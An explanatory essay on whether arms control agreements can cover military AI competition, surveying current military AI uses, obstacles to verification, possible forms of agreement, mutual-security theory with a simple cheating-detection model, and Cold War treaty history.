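# Can arms control agreements cover military competition in AI?

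## Arms control and the military uses of AI

Arms control is agreement among states, formal or tacit, to restrain the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. States now compete to equip their armed forces with artificial intelligence, and some governments, scholars and campaigners propose to limit that competition by agreement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, base this idea on the economist Thomas Schelling's 1961 argument that one side's loss in war does not always equal the other's gain, so even enemies can find terms that benefit both. Rivals that distrust each other can still sign if each judges itself at least as safe with the agreement as without it.

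Arms control agreements take several forms. The simplest is a ban, such as the treaty that forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile anti-personnel land mines. Some agreements instead cap the number of weapons each side may have, as the New START treaty did for United States and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Others restrict how forces use their weapons. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War but found that doing so left its submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. Lamberth and Scharre use this case in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* to show how a rule can fail once fighting starts. Still other agreements, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, aim to keep the underlying technology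 away from states that lack the weapon.

Confidence-building measures are the mildest form. They reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should manoeuvre and signal when they met. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish such measures from arms control proper because their purpose is transparency rather than an agreed limit. The distinction has some practical importance because a government that refuses any limit on its military AI might still accept a hotline.

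An agreement does not have to be written down. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has made little difference to whether states keep to it. The United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement, while states broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War. States comply mostly because they fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind.

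### What armed forces use AI for in 2026

Most of the public record on military uses of AI is American, because American commanders testify before Congress and brief the press. The least dramatic use is intelligence analysis. The director of the US agency that interprets satellite imagery told a House subcommittee on 16 April that analysts sort images faster by using computer vision to detect objects automatically (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). The agency expects its incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, far more than people could look through unaided.

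Targeting support is a step closer to the fighting. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, with the help of the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, described the assault as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). The software sifts data and helps produce a list of targets, but it does not fire weapons. Cooper said AI tools can now do this kind of work in seconds, when it used to take hours or days (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

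In drones, some of the AI runs on the weapon itself. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in the three months to early September 2026, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). A loitering munition is a drone that flies to an area, finds its target and destroys itself in hitting it. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and an optical system that can detect, track and engage a target autonomously, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That comes close to an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, but it is hard to tell from outside how close. A Russian security source said that most of Ukraine's drones fly pre-programmed routes to their targets, which suggests that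 people had often chosen the target before launch.

Commanders also use AI to follow a battle and decide what to do next. In August 2026 NATO announced that its own version of Maven had reached full operational capability after extensive tests at its operational headquarters, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The US Army tried AI-supported command in an April exercise that used live data to simulate a long-distance battle across the South China Sea. According to an account on DVIDS, the US military's news service, the army's position is that the technology should "enhance, but not supplant" a leader's judgment.

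Militaries also use AI in cyber operations, where attack and defence both already consist of software. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told the Senate on 28 April that US Cyber Command, which he heads, uses AI to collect data, detect intruders, exploit weaknesses in networks, manoeuvre within them and command its own forces. He said adversaries use AI for similar purposes. Pentagon testimony from the same month supports him. Sutton (2026) cited industry reports that attackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used AI, and a finding by Google that attackers used its Gemini model at every stage of an operation.

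It is less clear whether these tools win wars. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But armed forces now depend on these tools, and that alone changes the prospects for a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states sometimes find it easier to ban a weapon before their forces have come to rely on it. It is too late to do that for targeting support and AI-guided munitions.

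### Why AI fits badly into a treaty

AI is difficult to cover in arms control agreements partly because it is software. A missile with an advanced targeting algorithm can look just like a missile without one, and a state could change the algorithm after inspectors leave. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that ceilings suit warheads because inspectors can count them, but AI systems are not easy to count. Spending on AI is also hard to measure. The article relies on an outside estimate, which it treats as crude, that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

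AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military purposes. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, and a treaty against all military AI to a nineteenth-century pledge not to industrialize. The comparison has become more apt since they made it in 2023, because the most capable models are now general-purpose and the same product can serve an office worker or a naval planner. In 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to target US naval forces with its commercial model Claude, as reported in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). The attempt did not require a military laboratory to build anything. Because so many states and companies can obtain the technology, a limit would have little effect unless a great many of them accepted it.

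Private firms build most AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons and could therefore bargain over something they owned. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that companies competing for commercial primacy may give national interests less weight. Governments and their suppliers can also come into conflict. In spring 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use its technology, and the company sued, DefenseScoop reported. Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating for access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Armed forces also don't depend on the firms of their own country. Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Axios that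 the command was building systems that could switch between models from any vendor, even an open-source model made in China.

Finally, AI improves quickly, and treaties take years to negotiate. Before the First World War, states failed to anticipate how chemical weapons would develop. They banned only poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany was technically within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Negotiators who defined a dangerous AI system today would face the same problem much sooner.

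These reasons to doubt a general treaty on AI are weaker when applied to a narrow one. No nineteenth-century power proposed to ban the internal combustion engine, yet governments later negotiated over submarines and aircraft, with mixed results. Lamberth and Scharre expect any success with AI to come the same way, one application at a time.

### What an agreement could regulate

An agreement to limit military AI could take at least four forms. It could govern who makes a decision, what a weapon may do, how much computing power goes into a model, or how states communicate with each other.

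States might agree on a rule about who makes a decision, for instance that only a person may order the launch of a nuclear weapon. Such a rule is short and easy to understand, but an adversary would probably have no way to observe whether a state kept it. It is also unclear how much the human contributes. Cooper said during the Iran campaign that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. On the first day of that campaign, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to secure human control, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans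 can authenticate, critics warn*. If an officer has seconds to review each target, a treaty that requires only the officer's approval does very little to secure human control.

Other proposals concern the weapons themselves. They might prohibit weapons that select human targets on their own, or set rules for how an armed, uncrewed ship behaves near other vessels. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features that outsiders can see. For example, states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, autonomous or not, to avoid disputes about what the software does. But they would also have to give up drones that nobody objected to.

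A limit on computing power applies much earlier, before anyone has built a weapon. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Training compute is the total number of those calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, which are physical objects that a state can track. Between 2010 and 2022 the compute used to train the leading models grew ten billionfold, according to Lamberth and Scharre, so a ceiling would bind only the few organizations able to pay for it. But a finished model needs far less computing power to run than to train, and a thief can copy it. The US restrictions on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, also rely on states' ability to track chips, but they are not arms control because China never agreed to them.

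Agreements on communication do not restrict any technology. Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels, modeled on the 1972 agreement on warships. Under such an agreement, if an uncrewed boat rammed a foreign patrol ship, the two governments would already have a procedure for finding out whether anyone had intended the collision.

A limit on one kind of military AI may leave the others untouched. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, because officers approve the targets. A ceiling on training compute would not restrict the Hornet, because software that steers a small munition needs far less computing power than a leading model. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not affect cyber operations. People who favour "arms control for AI" can therefore want agreements that have no clause in common.

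### Four positions

The debate has four main positions. Opponents of any arms control for AI argue that limits would hold back the states that obey them while rivals pulled ahead. A more hopeful group wants small steps between the United States and China, the two leading military and AI powers, starting with talks and confidence-building measures. In an essay for the Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, Peter Quaranto argues more broadly that countries unwilling to sign a treaty can still take voluntary or bilateral steps, because they share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation. A third group wants rules on particular uses, above all binding law on autonomous weapons. Quaranto counts more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty, with the United States among the powerful states opposed. The most ambitious proposals would limit frontier AI, meaning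 the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because their supporters think the greatest danger is what such models could do in anyone's hands.

People who hold these positions disagree about whether rivals share an interest in restraint, whether each could check that the other complied, and whether an agreement would last once the technology or the balance of power changed.

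## Why an arms agreement must leave both sides safer

No court or police force can make a great power keep an arms agreement. A government that thinks a treaty endangers it can refuse to sign, cheat or withdraw, so both sides must continue to feel at least as safe with the treaty as without it. This condition is known as mutual security. Cold War diplomats and strategists wrote versions of it into many documents, though they disagreed about whether it required abolishing nuclear weapons or protecting them from attack.

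### The principle from 1961 to 1982

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on this principle in the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), better known as the McCloy–Zorin principles after the negotiators John McCloy and Valerian Zorin. It required every measure to be balanced so that "at no stage" could any state or group of states "gain military advantage". Stages mattered because the two governments' goal was complete disarmament, in which every country would disband its army, destroy its weapons and close its military academies. A country could be in more danger partway through this process than before or after it. If all states scrapped their missiles before their tanks, for example, the state with the most tanks would have an advantage in the meantime. The governments therefore also agreed that each stage should begin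 only after a review confirmed that everyone had completed the previous one, and that no state could veto where international inspectors went. By April 1962 a United Nations committee had received a Soviet draft treaty and an American outline, but the two sides never agreed on a text.

Meanwhile, American strategists were working out what the principle meant for states that kept their nuclear weapons. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He wanted both sides to make those forces safer from surprise attack, which might involve no disarmament. The next year he and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which started from "the recognition of the common interest" that even potential enemies have in military matters. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*,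 recalls how strange this sounded in a country that still remembered McCarthyism. Hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin claimed that the superpowers had strong reasons to cooperate over weapons, where most people assumed their interests were most opposed.

Early writers on arms control worried about a war that neither side wanted. If striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Each side's preparations then confirm the other's fears. The remedy is to protect both sides' missiles so that neither gains by striking first, which implies that a government can be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy. Jervis notes that they rarely stated this conclusion so bluntly.

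American and Soviet leaders adopted some of this language during the détente of the 1970s. In the *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972, reproduced by the American Presidency Project), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" was inconsistent with preventing nuclear war, and that each would recognize the other's security interests on the basis of equality. In 1973 the two governments wrote "equal security interests" into the guidelines for their next arms talks (text in the United Nations treaty collection). Neither document defined an advantage. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the 1972 declaration was a Soviet draft that Washington accepted almost unchanged, and it concealed the rivalry's central conflicts. The criticism has force because two states can renounce advantage while disagreeing about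 which of them already has one.

At a special session on disarmament in 1978, the UN's member states repeated the 1961 rule that no state should gain an advantage at any stage. The *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly* also set the goal of "undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments and military forces". The member states rejected the strategists' approach, declaring that lasting peace could not rest on "a precarious balance of deterrence".

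Four years later, an independent commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, put forward an idea it called common security. Its 17 members included a former US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and a member of the Soviet Central Committee, Georgi Arbatov, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*. The commission wrote that "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense", as quoted in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Policies for Common Security* (1985). Earlier documents had required that an agreement not endanger its parties. The Palme Commission also claimed that no country can make itself safe on its own in the long run, because its safety depends on how its adversaries react. That may be true of some weapons but not others. For example, a country surrounded by ocean can do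 a great deal for its own safety with good coastal guns, without needing any other country's agreement.

### Equal numbers, equal security and mutual vulnerability

These documents use different standards of safety. Security is "undiminished" if a state is at least as safe as it was before the agreement, and "equal" if it is as safe as its rival. But a state decides whether to keep an agreement by comparing it with the future it expects without one. A state whose lead is shrinking might therefore accept a treaty that leaves it less safe than it is today, because it expects to be even less safe after ten years of unrestricted competition.

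An arms agreement can cut both sides' weapons equally and still leave both less safe. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, considered a limit on missiles by asking how many would survive a first strike. Suppose that each side needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate convincingly, and that an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If each side has 200 missiles, an attacker that fires all of its missiles destroys about 100 and leaves about 100, which is just enough. If a treaty cuts each side to 100, only about 50 survive, which is too few to retaliate convincingly. Each side then has more reason to fear a first strike and more reason to launch one.

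Technology can do the same damage without any change in the number of missiles. If both sides keep 200 missiles but put three warheads on each, an attacker can aim three warheads at each of the other side's missiles. Only 25 of the 200 then survive. Schelling warned that thinking about surprise attack could reverse the usual answers about disarmament. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, left open whether arms control would reduce the level of arms at all.

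Many strategists preferred mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can protect its cities or destroy the forces that threaten them. The exact number of weapons then matters much less. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of missiles carried on submarines. These are of little use for hunting other submarines, so each side can build as many as it wants without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. Missile defences look purely protective but have the opposite effect, because a country that could shield its cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis concedes that numbers may still matter if leaders believe they do, since a government that thinks its larger arsenal gives it an edge will be more stubborn in a crisis.

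Unequal forces can also leave both sides safe. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was too small to win far from home, while the American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases to attack Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as a strength "insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". But the margin was narrow. At a conference in 1930 Japan asked for 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and its spokesman said that if the Americans insisted on 60, they would seem to want the option of attacking.

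### When one state's safety threatens another

Jervis's article explains why such a bargain is sometimes easy for rivals to find and sometimes nearly impossible. He starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such an option.

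Governments may also fail to see that restraint is possible. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did. In the last case, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

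The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which affects both spending and timing. If fifty cents of defence can offset a dollar of attack, a state can answer a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million. The rival might then add $25 million, and the increases soon become small. If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, every round is larger than the last. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace has a reason to move early if the side that strikes first is likely to win, but it can safely wait if the defender is likely to win.

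The second variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, states that are content with what they have can recognize one another, and an aggressor reveals its intentions when it starts buying weapons for attack. A ban on offensive weapons also becomes an obvious treaty to negotiate. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon's character depends on which end of it one is looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles support his point, since they seem defensive but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis answers that some cases are still clear. A fort cannot advance into enemy territory, and most delegates at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker.

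The two variables together give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | World 1: Peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first. Arms races are likely. | World 2: The dilemma remains, but rivals can often both be secure. Most of history comes closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | World 3: States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may succeed. A build-up gives warning. | World 4: States can protect themselves without threatening others, and attack rarely pays. |

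Arms control is hardest in the first world and hardly needed in the fourth. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 behaved much like the first world, with arms races and a rush to mobilize, but he argues that the technology of the time belonged to the fourth. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into the enemy's territory. An agreement therefore has to fit what governments believe about weapons, and they have little experience on which to judge new ones.

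Much military AI seems to belong in the top row of the table. Software that finds flaws in a network, for example, can be used both to repair them and to break in. AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation* applies Jervis's framework and argues, more hopefully, that advanced AI could move rivals into the fourth world by designing defensive weapons, and ways of verifying them, on a huge scale. In its illustrative payoffs, cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while domination is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. Domination adds little for the winner because, in the essay's view, cooperation would already bring both sides great wealth. But the argument depends on defensive systems that nobody has yet built, and rivals would still have to get through the period before they existed.

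### When cheating does not pay

Even if an agreement would make both sides safer, each might do better still by cheating while the other complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. When the game is played only once, both cheat. Jervis points out that cooperation becomes possible if the players expect the game to repeat indefinitely, because a state that cheats now gives up the benefits of cooperation later.

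A simple model shows how quickly the other side has to detect cheating. A state gets R in each period of mutual restraint, P in each period of mutual racing, and T in each period of undetected cheating, where T > R > P. Detection takes d periods, after which both sides race permanently. The discount factor D, between 0 and 1, is the value of a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now.

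A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − D) in total. A state that cheats gets T for d periods and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − D^d) + P × D^d] / (1 − D).

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating when R is at least T(1 − D^d) + P × D^d. Rearranged, the condition is

D^d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The left side is the weight a state gives to what happens after detection, and it shrinks as detection takes longer. The right side is the extra gain from cheating divided by how much worse an arms race is for the state than successful cheating.

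If R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and D = 0.9, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. 0.9^6 is 0.53, which is above 0.5, but 0.9^7 is 0.48, so the other side must catch cheating within six periods. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six periods and 30.9 if it lasts seven. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such payoffs for a real rivalry.

A less patient government, with D = 0.8, will cheat unless it expects to be caught within three periods. A government that doesn't much mind an arms race also needs closer watching. For the more patient government, the limit on detection time rises from six periods to eight if racing is worth 0 instead of 1, and falls to three if racing is worth 2.

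Inspection helps by reducing d. Jervis also recommends Schelling's idea of breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. This way, neither side can gain much from a single act of cheating, and each can see how the other behaved before taking the next step.

The condition leaves out what happens to the victim of cheating, although Jervis considers the fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma. This omission matters when a state decides whether to sign. Suppose a government thinks its rival might cheat from the first day and go undetected for six periods, and compares signing with an arms race from the start. If the victim gets 0 in each of those six periods, signing is better if the chance of cheating is below about 81 percent. If it gets −20, because its survival is at risk, the chance has to be below about 17 percent. American officials disagreed about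 how much harm falling behind would do when they debated whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the country could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, whereas supporters warned that if the Soviet Union got ahead, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

In the model, monitors also never make mistakes. Real monitoring produces false alarms, and if both sides respond to every alarm by racing permanently, one error ends the agreement. A government could instead retaliate for a while and then renegotiate, but milder punishment makes cheating more tempting. The model also keeps the payoffs fixed, although new technology can make cheating more profitable from one year to the next. It has only two players, and neither has elections, rival ministries or a successor who might think differently. Finally, a cheat in the model always faces a capable rival when the punishment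 begins, but a state that could gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed would have no punishment to fear.

### Agreements signed for advantage

Governments often sign arms control agreements for less cooperative reasons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) quotes the historian John Maurer's remark that "arms control is not always a cooperative enterprise", and the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is an example. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests that remained legal. In private he urged West Germany's chancellor to join the United States in expanding their forces. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) argues that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages. For AI and other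 new technologies, it recommends accepting this and restricting only the most destabilizing uses while the competition continues.

This history is hard to reconcile with the 1961 rule that no state may gain a military advantage. But it is compatible with mutual security, because an agreement can make both states safer even if it helps one more. The Soviet Union also signed the test ban, and Cameron traces its interest partly to fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. A country without nuclear weapons would find it much harder to develop them without testing in the atmosphere. Each superpower could regard the treaty as a success because they had different worries. Péczeli also thinks the competitive view is close to Schelling and Halperin's own, since they treated arms control and deterrence as two means to the same national ends.

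In Jervis's terms, how unequal the gains from an arms agreement can be depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is stronger, a state can let its rival gain more from a treaty because the rival can't turn that gain into a successful attack. If attack is stronger, even a small relative gain may decide a war, and a treaty that appears to make a state safer may soon leave it unable to defend itself against its rival.

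The principle predicts that an agreement will fail once a party that is able to leave decides it would be safer outside. A signature alone can't count as proof that the signatory expected to be safer, because then every agreement would satisfy the principle. The limits that the Treaty of Versailles placed on Germany's armed forces in 1919 fit the prediction. Germany accepted them because refusal meant renewed war, and it openly repudiated them in 1935, when it no longer expected the victors to enforce them.

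An agreement that makes its signatories safer can still worry their allies. Cameron writes that European governments in both blocs distrusted cooperation between the superpowers, which seemed to preserve superpower dominance at the allies' expense. To reassure its allies, the United States kept improving its nuclear forces, even where this undermined the stability that Schelling wanted.

The principle is weakest when a state wants conquest more than safety. The British tried to conciliate Germany in the 1930s partly because they thought Hitler had limited grievances. Jervis observes that the two sides are interchangeable in the theory of arms control, whereas in many theories of war particular aggressive states are the cause. Against such a state, a government may want to keep the enemy's forces vulnerable, and the strategist Colin Gray argued that the United States could not accept a balance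 so stable that it ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Even bitter enemies can share some interests. In the Second World War, for example, neither side used poison gas against the other's armies in Europe. But they may have to wait a long time for the politics to change. Jervis attributes the breakthroughs in arms control at the end of the Cold War less to new ideas or technology than to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms inside the Soviet Union.

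## How Cold War treaties applied the principle

The superpowers signed their first major arms treaty in 1963, two years after they agreed that no state should gain an advantage from disarmament. More treaties followed over the next three decades. They varied widely in what they limited, how each side checked the other's compliance and how long they lasted.

| Agreement | In force | What it limited | How the parties checked |
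|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Since 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Sensors outside the other's territory |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | All biological weapons | No inspection system |
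| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection until 2001, satellites throughout |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Since 1992 (Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023) | Tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons | Data exchange and on-site inspection |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Data exchange and on-site inspection |
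| New START | 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear weapons, at lower levels | Data exchange until 2023, on-site inspection until 2020 |

### The test ban

By the early 1960s nuclear tests frightened people far from any test site. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Governments also worried that more countries would get the bomb, above all West Germany and China. A ban on all tests would have helped with both problems, and in early 1963 the superpowers seemed close to agreeing on one.

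The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspections, among other things, when they negotiated a ban on underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The United States, which had once asked for 20, wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. An inspection could settle a doubtful case, but it also gave the inspectors a chance to spy.

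A country could muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, which gave opponents of a full test ban a real technical argument. How much this mattered depended on the local rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed that all three would favour a country trying to cheat. Supporters of the ban replied that the trick would be hard to carry out and damaging if discovered. Better instruments could narrow this disagreement, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

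The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory, for example by collecting radioactive debris from the air. It left underground tests legal, which avoided the problem of verifying a ban on them.

Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes an unwritten bargain over Germany that did much to make the treaty acceptable. If the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone, West Germany would have less reason to want nuclear weapons, and West Germany would be wise not to seek them if it wanted Berlin protected. The United States also promised to keep a sizeable force in West Germany more or less permanently. Khrushchev was open to such terms because his defeat in the Cuban missile crisis had persuaded him that confrontation no longer worked.

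The treaty is still in force, partly because it restricted the superpowers so little. Each carried out more underground tests after 1963 than it had carried out tests of any kind before. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. A comprehensive ban followed in 1996, with a monitoring system based on two decades of work by an international group of scientists. That ban has never entered into force, so restraint on underground testing depends on voluntary moratoriums. In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Vladimir Putin responded by requesting proposals on resuming Russian tests, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. In September 2026 Russia said it was still observing the moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1990 (Moskva 24's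 *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026)).

### Missile defences and launchers in 1972

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) so fast that it was about to reach parity, or rough equality of military strength, with the United States. The Americans feared that it might not stop there. The Soviet Union feared American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which used more advanced technology than its own.

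A missile shield is most useful to the side that strikes first, because it then has to stop only the missiles that survive the strike. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and its enemy has 200 interceptors, each of which stops one missile. If the country fires everything, 800 missiles get through. But if the enemy has already destroyed 900 of them in a surprise attack, the interceptors can stop all of the remaining 100. The ABM Treaty limited such shields to preserve the mutual vulnerability that many strategists preferred.

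Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. They had signed the treaty in May 1972, on the same day as the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, and the two agreements are together known as SALT I. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep about 1,050 launchers for land-based ICBMs, and the Soviet Union could keep 1,618. If they scrapped older launchers, the United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950.

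These ceilings favoured the Soviet Union, and Senator Henry Jackson complained that Nixon had given too much away. Nixon privately shared many of the critics' doubts, but Cameron shows that he had few alternatives. Funding for the American ABM system had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, the Vietnam War had turned much of the country against military spending, and Congress was unlikely to pay for new missiles to match the Soviet ones. Nixon said publicly that the accords had "enhanced the security of both nations". He could defend that claim by the standard of the previous section, because the Soviet lead in launchers would probably have been larger without the accords. The Soviet Union got a limit on the technology it feared and recognition as an equal, which it also valued.

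Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. For this, the treaties relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, used without entering the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. This worked because a missile silo takes months to dig and is hard to disguise. The Soviet Union still violated the ABM Treaty later by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, but American satellites found it.

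### The failure to limit multiple warheads

SALT I counted launchers just as they were becoming a poor measure of strength. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. A main argument for them was that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The United States kept adding warheads even after the ABM Treaty restricted those defences to almost nothing.

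Both governments proposed a MIRV ban in 1970, on terms that the other was almost certain to refuse. The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment, verified by inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and it had not yet tested a MIRV, so the ban would have left it permanently behind. It offered instead to ban production and deployment but allow testing. That would have let it catch up, and the Americans would have had no way to check what was inside Soviet missiles.

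A ban on missiles with several independently targeted warheads would have been easiest to verify before testing was complete. Radars and ships can track a flight test and detect several warheads falling toward different points. Once a design works, a satellite photograph of a closed silo doesn't show whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union seriously discussed a ban, the United States had been testing for more than a year and a half.

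American leaders also had little desire to limit multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). After accepting fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, the Nixon administration reassured its critics that the United States would still lead in warheads, with around 3,200 MIRVs when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, considered such improvements essential to American promises to protect allies. Cameron describes the result as an arms race redirected into technology, where the United States was traditionally strong.

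The lead lasted about five years. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. SALT I had left it with 308 launchers for its heaviest type, which later carried ten warheads per missile. That allowed 3,080 warheads, or nearly three for every American silo, without exceeding the launcher ceiling. If each warhead had an even chance of destroying a silo, as in the previous section's example, three per silo would leave only one American missile in eight. The United States would still have had its submarines, so it was never close to being disarmed, but the vulnerability of its silos dominated American defence debates around 1980. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

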